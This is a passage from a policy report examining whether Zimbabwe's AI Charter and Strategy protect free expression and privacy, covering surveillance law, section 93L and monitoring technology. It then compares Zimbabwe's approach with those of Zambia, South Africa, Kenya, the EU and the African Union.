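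Magaya expects the council and the Implementation Office to be working by 2030, if only on a small scale, along with successful pilots in two or three sectors. Magaya thinks a fully working regulator with a record of enforcement is unlikely by then, given the present schedule and resources. The sandbox offers an earlier test, because Magaya thinks POTRAZ could realistically open it by December 2026, when the Foundation Building phase ends.

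## Would the Charter protect free expression and privacy?

The Charter's complaints process could help people when an AI system affects their speech or misuses their personal data, but the Charter probably offers little protection against state surveillance. The principles that ministers and the press have attributed to it include neither free expression nor privacy, and a Cabinet policy cannot override the laws that let the state intercept communications.

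Most of the published concerns come from MISA Zimbabwe and CIPESA, and they are about the Strategy. MISA Zimbabwe's two analyses appeared in June and July 2026, months before Cabinet approved the Charter.

### The National Reality Check Platform

The Strategy proposes a National Reality Check Platform, an AI system that would verify claims in the media and in government communications. Its stated purpose is to counter misinformation. According to MISA Zimbabwe, the Strategy does not specify who would run the platform, what criteria it would use or what safeguards would apply.

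Misinformation is a real problem in Zimbabwe. Msonza describes two manipulated recordings from around the August 2023 election. One was audio edited to suggest that the opposition leader Nelson Chamisa supported reversing land reform. The other was a fabricated clip in which President Mnangagwa appeared to concede defeat early.

MISA Zimbabwe fears that the platform could go from checking claims to controlling which ones people see. An ordinary fact-checker publishes its evidence, and readers can make up their own minds. A state platform could do more harm if social media companies had to hide the stories it rated false, or if the police treated its ratings as grounds for investigation.

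Section 164C of the Criminal Law Code, which the Cyber and Data Protection Act added, already makes it a crime to distribute false data about an identifiable person, knowing it is false and intending to cause psychological or economic harm. MISA Zimbabwe says the authorities have used this offence against journalists for speech that the Constitution protects.

Suppose a reporter in Mutare publishes an accurate story about a bribe, based on confidential documents. The platform finds no support for it in public records and labels it false. Prosecutors might argue that anyone who left the story online after seeing the label knew it was false, even though the label would not prove that the reporter had lied. The reporter might then have to choose between revealing a source and taking down a true story.

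According to MISA Zimbabwe, the missing safeguards are independent oversight and transparent criteria. The government could also support existing independent fact-checkers. Msonza writes that ZimFact and FactCheckZW checked viral claims during the 2023–2024 election periods and exposed a forged White House letter congratulating Mnangagwa. One project reached more than 100,000 people on Facebook, a small share of Zimbabwe's internet users. But independent fact-checkers can correct one another and check the government without working for it.

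### Data sovereignty and state control

Project Pangolin, the planned national data platform, would bring scattered government data together. MISA Zimbabwe interprets the Strategy as a plan that "implicitly supports" centralisation. The platform's design could increase or reduce the risk from centralisation.

The main danger is "mission creep", in which officials use data for something other than its original purpose. For example, a clinic might record a patient's address to arrange treatment, and the police might later use that record to find a protester. A central store would also be a more attractive target for hackers, and stolen fingerprints, unlike passwords, cannot be changed.

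The Strategy also refers repeatedly to sovereignty and the national interest without defining them. MISA Zimbabwe says similar language has been used to justify restrictions on expression. Leaving the national interest undefined could make it easier for an official to approve the search for the protester.

In its July analysis, MISA Zimbabwe recommends building three data protection principles into AI governance: collecting only the data a task requires, using it only for the purpose for which it was collected, and making organisations accountable for both. Project Pangolin could meet much of this by giving researchers data without names and leaving identifiable records with the hospitals and schools that collected them. But even without a name, a patient's age, village and rare illness may be enough to identify them.

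MISA Zimbabwe has similar concerns about a planned AI–Cybersecurity Fusion Centre. The centre would use AI to detect and respond to cyberattacks in real time, which would require it to monitor networks continuously. This could usefully detect thousands of attempts to log in to a tax office's server, but similar tools could reveal whom a journalist contacts and when. People who suspect such monitoring may censor themselves even if nobody is watching them.

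According to MISA Zimbabwe, the Strategy sets no explicit limits on what data the centre may collect, how long it may keep them or how it may use them. It is also unclear how someone could challenge an action taken because the software assessed them as a threat. Clear limits and a right of appeal would address much of this concern without preventing the centre from stopping attacks.

### Safeguards without legal force

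MISA Zimbabwe considers the Strategy's lack of legal force the central problem for free expression and privacy. This weakens the safeguards more than it weakens the plans for data platforms and monitoring. The government can often buy cameras or connect databases using powers and money it already has, but citizens cannot enforce limits on those systems until those limits become law. Monitoring could therefore begin years before citizens have enforceable protections.

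The Strategy relies on the Cyber and Data Protection Act as its basic safeguard. But Veritas, a legal information group, argues in *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (The Zimbabwean, 2026) that the Act is too broad and often vague, and that some of the crimes it created could discourage free expression and association. Enforcing the whole Act more strictly could therefore protect a journalist's personal data but also put the journalist at greater risk of prosecution.

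Msonza's recommendations for CIPESA are more specific than Wanyama's call for stronger safeguards. They include human rights and gender impact assessments for high-risk systems, audits, ways for people to seek redress, and public disclosure of the AI systems the government buys and uses. Disclosure would cost the least and be a good place to start, because auditors and courts cannot examine a system they don't know exists.

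### Unequal access

The Strategy's main measures for improving access to information are Project Pangolin, a public dashboard and the Nzwisiso.ai literacy campaign. MISA Zimbabwe objects that making information available does not make it accessible. People with fast connections and good digital skills would benefit most, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

The cost of mobile data and smartphones may keep some people from opening an official dashboard. Msonza gives a price of US$3–4 for a gigabyte of mobile data in 2024 and, elsewhere in the same study, up to US$5–10. The cheapest good smartphones cost about US$69. MISA Zimbabwe also cites a Trust and Safety Index that found low confidence in online privacy and in government websites and apps, so some people who can open a dashboard may not believe it.

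AI can also exclude people from offline services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Msonza, public statements described a "sophisticated algorithm" that used bank and mobile-wallet data to choose who received relief payments. One person interviewed for the study worried that it had excluded people who should have qualified. This is plausible, since the algorithm would have little data on someone without a bank account or mobile wallet, but the study doesn't show how many people the algorithm missed.

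MISA Zimbabwe recommends developing AI terms in local languages so that more people can understand the literacy campaign. People Msonza interviewed wanted the government to improve access and affordability before expanding AI. Offices could keep paper forms and staffed counters, which would help people immediately.

### Surveillance law and section 93L

The state's powers to monitor communications are older than the Strategy. In 2004, the Supreme Court struck down provisions of the Postal and Telecommunications Act that authorised bulk interception, Saki writes in the African Human Rights Law Journal. The Interception of Communications Act followed in August 2007. ZimLII's *Interception of Communications Act* defines intercepting a phone call or electronic message as listening to, recording or copying it. The heads of the security agencies can apply for warrants, and a minister, not a judge,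 issues them.

The Cybersecurity and Monitoring Centre, which operates under the Office of the President, is also part of this system. MISA Zimbabwe says the Centre has no judicial oversight.

The Postal and Telecommunications Amendment Bill, 2025 would go further. Bulawayo24's *Zimbabwe cabinet approves Postal and Telecoms Bill* reports that Cabinet has approved it and quotes Jenfan Muswere, then information minister, as saying it would regulate communications "through an independent regulatory authority". It was still a Bill when MISA Zimbabwe analysed it on 1 July 2026, and Parliament is not known to have passed it since.

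According to MISA Zimbabwe, section 93L of the Bill would let a private company or its employee detain a communication on mere suspicion, without first getting a court warrant. The Prosecutor-General, who heads the public prosecution service, would authorise the detention only afterwards. Even the 2007 Act requires a minister's approval before an interception, so section 93L would remove an existing check.

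Detaining a communication means holding it back from the person it was sent to. The 2007 Act uses the word for postal items, such as letters and parcels, so section 93L may mainly concern the post. MISA Zimbabwe's broader term, "communications", could also cover emails and text messages. In its analysis, MISA Zimbabwe does not explain how soon a company would have to seek authorisation, or what would happen to the communication if the Prosecutor-General refused.

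Section 57(d) of the Constitution protects the privacy of people's communications. The Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry, notes that section 86(2) allows a law of general application to limit this right. Any limit must be fair, reasonable, necessary and justifiable in a democratic society.

MISA Zimbabwe argues that section 93L would bypass section 57, which it says ordinarily requires court oversight before anyone interferes with private communications. Section 57 does not mention courts or warrants, so the argument is stronger if it rests on section 86(2). A postal worker who finds a parcel that might contain explosives cannot wait for a hearing. That justifies holding the parcel briefly, but it does not rule out review by a judge within a day or two. If a less intrusive rule would work as well, section 93L would be hard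 to defend as necessary.

The 2004 judgment would help anyone who challenged the provision, although the court decided that case under the previous constitution. A challenge could take years, and the people most affected might not know that their messages had been detained.

MISA Zimbabwe also warns that broad definitions of "cyber threats" or "national security" in the Bill could justify blocking content or shutting down networks. Zimbabwe had a nationwide internet shutdown in January 2019, and Msonza reports that internet service slowed during an opposition rally in February 2022.

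### Monitoring technology already in use

Msonza's 2025 study gives the fullest account of AI surveillance in Zimbabwe. It draws on nine interviews, official documents and many press reports, but its evidence is much better for some systems than for others.

| System | What Msonza reports | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition from the Chinese companies CloudWalk and Hikvision | Partnerships since 2018, intended for public places | Press reports; good evidence of plans, weak evidence of working systems |
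| New Harare "Cyber City" | Facial recognition in a development involving CloudWalk and Mulk International of the United Arab Emirates; press coverage in February 2023 | Uncertain; the study describes the system as installed in one place and planned in another |
| Smart Traffic Management System | Launch in May 2024, beginning in Harare and Bulawayo; nationwide expansion announced in June 2025 | Strong for the launch and number-plate recognition; weaker for facial recognition |
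| Cameras near courts, protest sites and the offices of non-governmental organisations | Activists described them in interviews | Personal accounts; no evidence that the cameras recognise faces |

The traffic system is therefore the best-documented example. Its cameras read number plates to enforce traffic rules, but officials and trade publications have also mentioned using it for crowd control and "monitoring of suspicious behaviour". It could threaten privacy even without recognising faces, because a record of the cars parked near an opposition rally would identify many of the people there.

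Msonza also mentions predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Msonza cites a wiki page about CloudWalk's facial recognition, which is poor evidence that the police use predictive software. Msonza found no public evidence of AI in the country's biometric voter registration or identity systems.

The study documents no case in which facial recognition led to the arrest of a journalist or activist. That is only slightly reassuring, since the government discloses little about the systems it uses. Surveillance of critics also doesn't depend on AI. Saki describes a case from before the 2007 Act in which a priest was put under surveillance with no legal basis or legitimate security purpose.

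### The government's case

The government has promised to respect rights. At the Strategy's launch, Mnangagwa called for fairness and pledged "a steadfast commitment to human dignity, privacy and security", according to The Herald's *Zimbabwe’s Algorithm of Empowerment*. Even MISA Zimbabwe, summarising its article in The Standard, *Zimbabwe AI dreams risk deepening inequality*, describes the ethical AI framework (apparently the Strategy's) as centred on human rights, privacy and due process.

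There is also a good argument for more control over national data, because foreign companies can profit from Zimbabweans' data while remaining largely out of reach of Zimbabwean courts. *Zimbabwe cabinet greenlights AI strategy* (Mushonga, 2025) reports that ICT minister Mavetera said the Strategy would "ensure data sovereignty while managing risks responsibly". Wanyama accepts that the Strategy's goals could help address "digital neo-colonialism", or foreign dominance of Africa's technology, if the government carries them out effectively.

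The CloudWalk partnership supports this argument but shows its main weakness. Msonza writes that the government reportedly gave the company Zimbabweans' biometric data to train its software. A strict rule on exporting data could have protected those people, but only if it also applied to the government. The Strategy's plans for "secure data marketplaces", which UN Zimbabwe mentions, raise the same issue, because selling medical records could be very harmful, even though selling rainfall records is not.

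Security is also a legitimate aim. A cyberattack on a hospital can delay treatment and expose patients' records, and a human team without automated tools may respond too slowly. This is a good reason to have the Fusion Centre, but responding to such attacks doesn't require the centre to read private messages or keep data indefinitely.

The government can also point to stricter enforcement of data protection. Telecompaper's *Potraz begins mandatory data protection inspections across Zimbabwe* reports that POTRAZ planned to begin inspections on 1 September 2026, prioritising organisations with large or sensitive collections of data, such as banks and healthcare providers. Results from these inspections, especially any involving government offices, would be better evidence than the President's pledge. No results are known so far, nor is any direct government reply to MISA Zimbabwe or CIPESA.

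### How far the Charter answers the concerns

Chuma reports the ICT minister's assurance that the Charter is aligned with the Constitution. That should mean it respects privacy and free expression. But officials already have to respect both, so the Charter would need more specific rules to add much protection.

The complaints process could help the Mutare reporter, but only if it let the reporter see the evidence behind the "false" label and appeal to someone independent of the platform. It would also have to be quick, because correcting the label six months later would do little for a news story.

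It would be much less useful against secret surveillance, since people rarely complain about monitoring they don't know about. An independent inspector with access to secret records could look for abuses without waiting for a complaint. The Charter reportedly includes oversight, but no account describes an inspector with such access.

Cabinet could also use the Charter to restrict the government's own use of AI. For instance, it could forbid ministries from using facial recognition at protests, or from connecting a database to Project Pangolin before an independent privacy assessment. Officials would have to obey such rules, but Cabinet could withdraw them as easily as it made them, and in private.

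The Charter's inclusion principle is relevant to unequal access, but it won't make mobile data cheaper. It could help more by requiring public offices to keep serving people who are offline.

### Defence and security

It is not known whether the Charter covers defence and security, which are among the Strategy's target sectors. None of the flagship projects the President announced at the launch was for defence, so the Fusion Centre is the clearest security plan described so far.

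The order that Whitehead reported in December requires every ministry and agency to appoint an AI liaison officer. Read literally, this includes the defence ministry and the ministry responsible for the police, and no exemption is known. But this is a small step, because an army could appoint a liaison officer and still keep its systems secret from the people who handle complaints.

Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing how a system detects attacks on a military network would help attackers. The case for secrecy is much weaker for police cameras on a public street, and the Charter could treat the two differently. Without that distinction, a broad exemption for "security" could cover the systems that most worry MISA Zimbabwe and CIPESA.

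Neither organisation is known to have responded to the Charter itself. News of its approval was less than three weeks old in early December, and a rights group would need the text to judge whether it addresses these concerns.

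## How does Zimbabwe's approach compare with those of other countries?

Zimbabwe's approach is common in Africa. The government sets out its aims for AI in a policy that citizens cannot enforce, and people harmed by automated decisions have to rely on data protection law. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) compares Nigeria with eight other African countries. By July 2026, seven of the nine had adopted a national AI strategy or policy, and none had a comprehensive AI law.

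A separate document on ethics is less common, but Egypt had one before Zimbabwe did. Egypt's national AI council published its Charter for Responsible AI in 2023, and the country now has a governance framework alongside its AI strategy.

The table compares Zimbabwe with three African countries and the European Union (EU).

| | Main AI document | Supervisor | Help for a person harmed by an automated decision | Penalties |
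|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Strategy and Charter | POTRAZ for personal data; AI bodies proposed | Objection under data law; Charter complaints process, details unknown | Fines and prison under data law; none known under the Charter |
| Zambia | Strategy | Data Protection Commissioner; AI council proposed | Objection under data law | Criminal penalties under data law |
| South Africa | Draft policy, withdrawn | Information Regulator for personal data | Objection under data law, sometimes with a right to respond | Fines of up to 10 million rand, or prison, under data law |
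| Kenya | Strategy; AI Bill stalled in the Senate | Data Protection Commissioner; Bill would add an AI Commissioner | Written notice and reconsideration under data law | Fines under data law; Bill would add fines and prison |
| EU | AI Act, a statute | National authorities and the European Commission | Human review under data law; explanation under the AI Act | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act |

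### Zambia

Zambia's arrangements are the closest to Zimbabwe's. According to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026), a National AI Council gives strategic guidance, technical working groups help with particular sectors, and the Ministry of Technology and Science coordinates the work. The ministry also coordinates the monitoring, so it has the same conflict of interest as Zimbabwe's proposed Implementation Office. However, Zambia's plan includes midterm and final evaluations, with published results.

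*Zambia* (2026), a country profile on an Oxford University website, describes the strategy as non-binding and the council as only proposed. People's enforceable rights come from the Data Protection Act of 2021. Section 62 gives them a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them significantly, with exceptions such as explicit consent or legal authorisation. In the profile's example, a suspect could object if a machine alone decided whether to grant bail. But section 62 might not apply if a magistrate simply signed whatever the software recommended. Zimbabwe's law has the same weakness because it uses the word "solely".

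Zambia's Data Protection Commissioner investigates complaints and can "compound" some offences, which ordinarily means accepting a payment instead of sending the case to court. That could resolve small cases much faster than in Zimbabwe, where the penalties require a conviction.

Neither the strategy nor section 62 does much about surveillance. In 2013 Zambia awarded the Chinese company ZTE a contract for a "Safe City" system, which has cost about US$250 million. Its cameras reportedly recognise faces and number plates, and no specialised independent body oversees the AI. If a police officer watches the screens and decides whom to stop, the decision is not purely automated, so section 62 probably does not apply.

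In April 2025, Zambia's Cabinet approved in principle a Bill to replace the data protection law with one that also covers AI. Fifteen months later, the government had not tabled it. The existing strategy may expire first, although the OECD gives its dates as both 2024–2026 and 2025–2027.

### South Africa

South Africa tried to write a detailed national policy before an AI law. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, after Cabinet approved it for public comment. According to Buza and Taha, it proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority.

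Two weeks later, News24 reported that the draft cited academic articles that did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without checking them. MyBroadband reports that the department suspended two officials as a precaution.

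Replacing the draft has taken much longer than withdrawing it:

- In May, Malatsi set up an independent panel of experts. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) gave January 2027 as the target for publishing a new draft for comment.
- On 5 June, Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that the department could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice followed on 12 June, as ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports.
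- By late October, the new draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.
- In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reports that MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act.

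The withdrawal took away no enforceable rights, because the draft had not created any. South Africans still have section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act, which restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling. Suppose a South African bank's software refuses someone a loan without any employee's involvement. If the bank relies on the section's exception for contracts, it must let the applicant respond and must explain enough of the software's logic for the response to be useful. Zimbabwe's Act has no equivalent requirement.

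South Africa also has a regulator that has used its powers against the government. In 2023 the Information Regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand for failing to comply with an order that followed a data breach. The same regulator enforces section 71, though this case did not involve AI.

### Kenya's AI Bill

Kenya has gone further towards an AI statute than Zimbabwe, although it has not passed one. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill would create an independent AI Commissioner who could investigate complaints, inspect systems, summon witnesses and impose fines. People affected by automated decisions would have a right to human intervention, and the law would apply to public bodies as well as companies.

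The Public Service Commission would interview candidates for Commissioner and send three names to the President, who would need Parliament's approval to appoint one. This process would make the Commissioner more independent than a committee chaired by the President. But the President could remove the Commissioner on a minister's recommendation, for incompetence or other reasons. This might discourage the Commissioner from challenging a project the government wanted.

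The Bill sorts AI into four levels of risk. Its "high risk" category covers systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture and finance. A two-person company with an app for identifying maize diseases might therefore have to assess the app's risks and effect on human rights before releasing it. Skipping the risk assessment could lead to a fine of up to 5 million shillings (a little under US$40,000), two years in prison, or both. The same maximum penalty applies to failing to assess a system's effect on jobs.

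In October, the Senate's technology committee rejected the Bill as too harsh for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Ngugi thinks the concern is reasonable, because many Kenyan start-ups adapt free software to local problems and have little money for compliance. But the rejection leaves the gaps the Bill was meant to fill.

Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with Kenya's AI Bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating on AI. No vote by the full Senate is known, so the Bill may still proceed. If the Senate accepts the recommendation, Kenya will follow the same order as Zimbabwe, with a policy first and perhaps a statute later.

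Kenyans would still have more protection from automated decisions than Zimbabweans. Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act requires an organisation to tell people in writing when it has made a significant decision about them by software alone. They can then ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision that does not rely on software alone.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the best-known comprehensive AI statute. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that decides whether people can borrow money. The largest fines, for banned uses, are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

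Magaya notes in African Law Matters that the Act took about four and a half years from the European Commission's White Paper in February 2020 to its entry into force in August 2024. Most of its duties were set to apply later. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2025. The main high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but Buza and Taha report that a regulation adopted in July postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A European bank's full duties for its lending software will therefore begin almost eight years after the White Paper.

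The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Magaya argues that if the EU could not keep to its timetable, Zimbabwe, which has far fewer regulators and compliance officers, should not expect to do the same work faster.

European borrowers have some protection despite the delay, because the GDPR has applied since May 2018. A bank that relies on consent or a contract to automate a loan decision must let the applicant get a person involved, give their side and contest the result. In Zimbabwe, a borrower who has validly consented to an automated decision has no express right to do any of this.

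Courts have also made the GDPR more useful. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. This makes it harder for a bank to argue that its employee, not the software, made the decision when the employee almost always followed the software's score. A Zimbabwean court could interpret the word "solely" in a similar way, but someone would first have to bring a case.

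The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects someone. The right will probably be of little use until the postponed rules apply, because it depends on which systems count as high-risk.

### The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It asks member states to write national AI strategies, train people, build infrastructure and manage the risks of AI. It recommends that governments start by applying existing laws, such as those on data protection, and then find and fill the gaps. It also calls for independent oversight. The strategy is guidance, so the African Union cannot penalise a government for ignoring it.

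Zimbabwe has followed the advice on planning by producing a national strategy. Wanyama finds in *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy* that the national strategy shares the continental strategy's emphasis on coordinated governance, digital sovereignty and uses of AI in farming, health and education. It also includes mining projects, in line with the continental aim of making better use of natural resources.

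Zimbabwe has made less progress on legal safeguards and independent oversight. Wanyama says the country still needs both, along with ways to hold organisations accountable. Magaya wants a comparison of the Strategy with existing data law, which would help the government find the gaps, but the government is not known to have published one.

The Charter's oversight mechanisms could meet the call for independent oversight if the people running them do not answer to the ministry they oversee. The available reports do not indicate whether they do.

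### Principles first or statute first?

Those who favour starting with principles argue that AI changes quickly and that strict rules could hold back a young industry. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, writes that governments are increasingly choosing "flexible, principles-based frameworks" over detailed early rules. Those who favour a statute argue that a person refused a loan needs an enforceable right and a regulator that can act without the government's permission.

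Zimbabwe's recent progress supports the claim that principles are faster than legislation. Whitehead reported the order to appoint AI liaison officers less than three weeks after the first news of the Charter's approval. Parliament could hardly have passed a careful AI law in that time. But appointing an officer does not yet give anyone a remedy, and policies can be slow too. South Africa published a discussion document in April 2024, and its new draft may not reach Cabinet until almost three years later.

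Less public scrutiny may partly explain Zimbabwe's speed. South Africa's false citations came to light because the government published the draft before adopting it. The text of Zimbabwe's Charter has not been found, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way. Magaya also notes that the Strategy has no published list of references and says that publishing a verified one would cost nothing. There is no evidence of false citations in the Charter or the Strategy, but a reference list would let people check the Strategy's citations.

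Flexibility is a weaker argument for relying on principles alone, because a statute can be flexible too. Kenya's Bill would let the government update its risk categories through regulations. Japan's AI law, in force since June 2025, sets up a national AI headquarters and supports research without placing obligations on AI providers, according to Buza and Taha. Zimbabwe could pass a short law that creates a regulator and gives people a few rights, and add the technical details later.

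The argument about capacity is much stronger. Zimbabwe has few specialists who could assess thousands of AI systems, and a law that nobody enforces can give people false confidence. Kenya's Bill would probably have been expensive for small companies to follow, and even the EU was not ready to apply its high-risk rules on time. These are good reasons not to copy the EU's AI Act, but weaker reasons to delay simple rights, such as notice of an automated decision and review by a person, which banks could provide with staff they already have.

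Waiting to legislate also has a disadvantage. Zambia's Cabinet agreed in principle to new legislation in April 2025, but this has not yet helped anyone object to a decision. The same could happen in Zimbabwe if the Charter reduces the pressure on the government to legislate.

Nigeria regulates some uses of AI without a general AI law. Its Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people a right to human intervention in automated decisions and a chance to contest them. A directive in effect since September 2025 requires organisations to assess the risks of automated decision-making. The Nigerian central bank's standards for software that detects money laundering also require independent yearly checks of AI models for accuracy and bias. If its existing powers allow it, the Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe could similarly decide who must run the Strategy's planned bias tests in banks, without waiting for a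 general AI law.

Starting with principles is therefore a reasonable choice for the government's own use of AI, where Cabinet can give orders immediately. For private companies, Zimbabwe would do better to add enforceable rights to notice and human review soon, and wait to pass a broader AI law until its regulators have more experience. The ICT minister may be able to create some of those rights under the existing data protection law.

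That would not settle who supervises the government. Cabinet can withdraw its own orders and reorganise bodies it set up, so a regulator that has to investigate ministries needs a statute to protect its powers and its members' jobs. The statute could copy Kenya's proposed appointment process but require an independent tribunal to approve the removal of any member.
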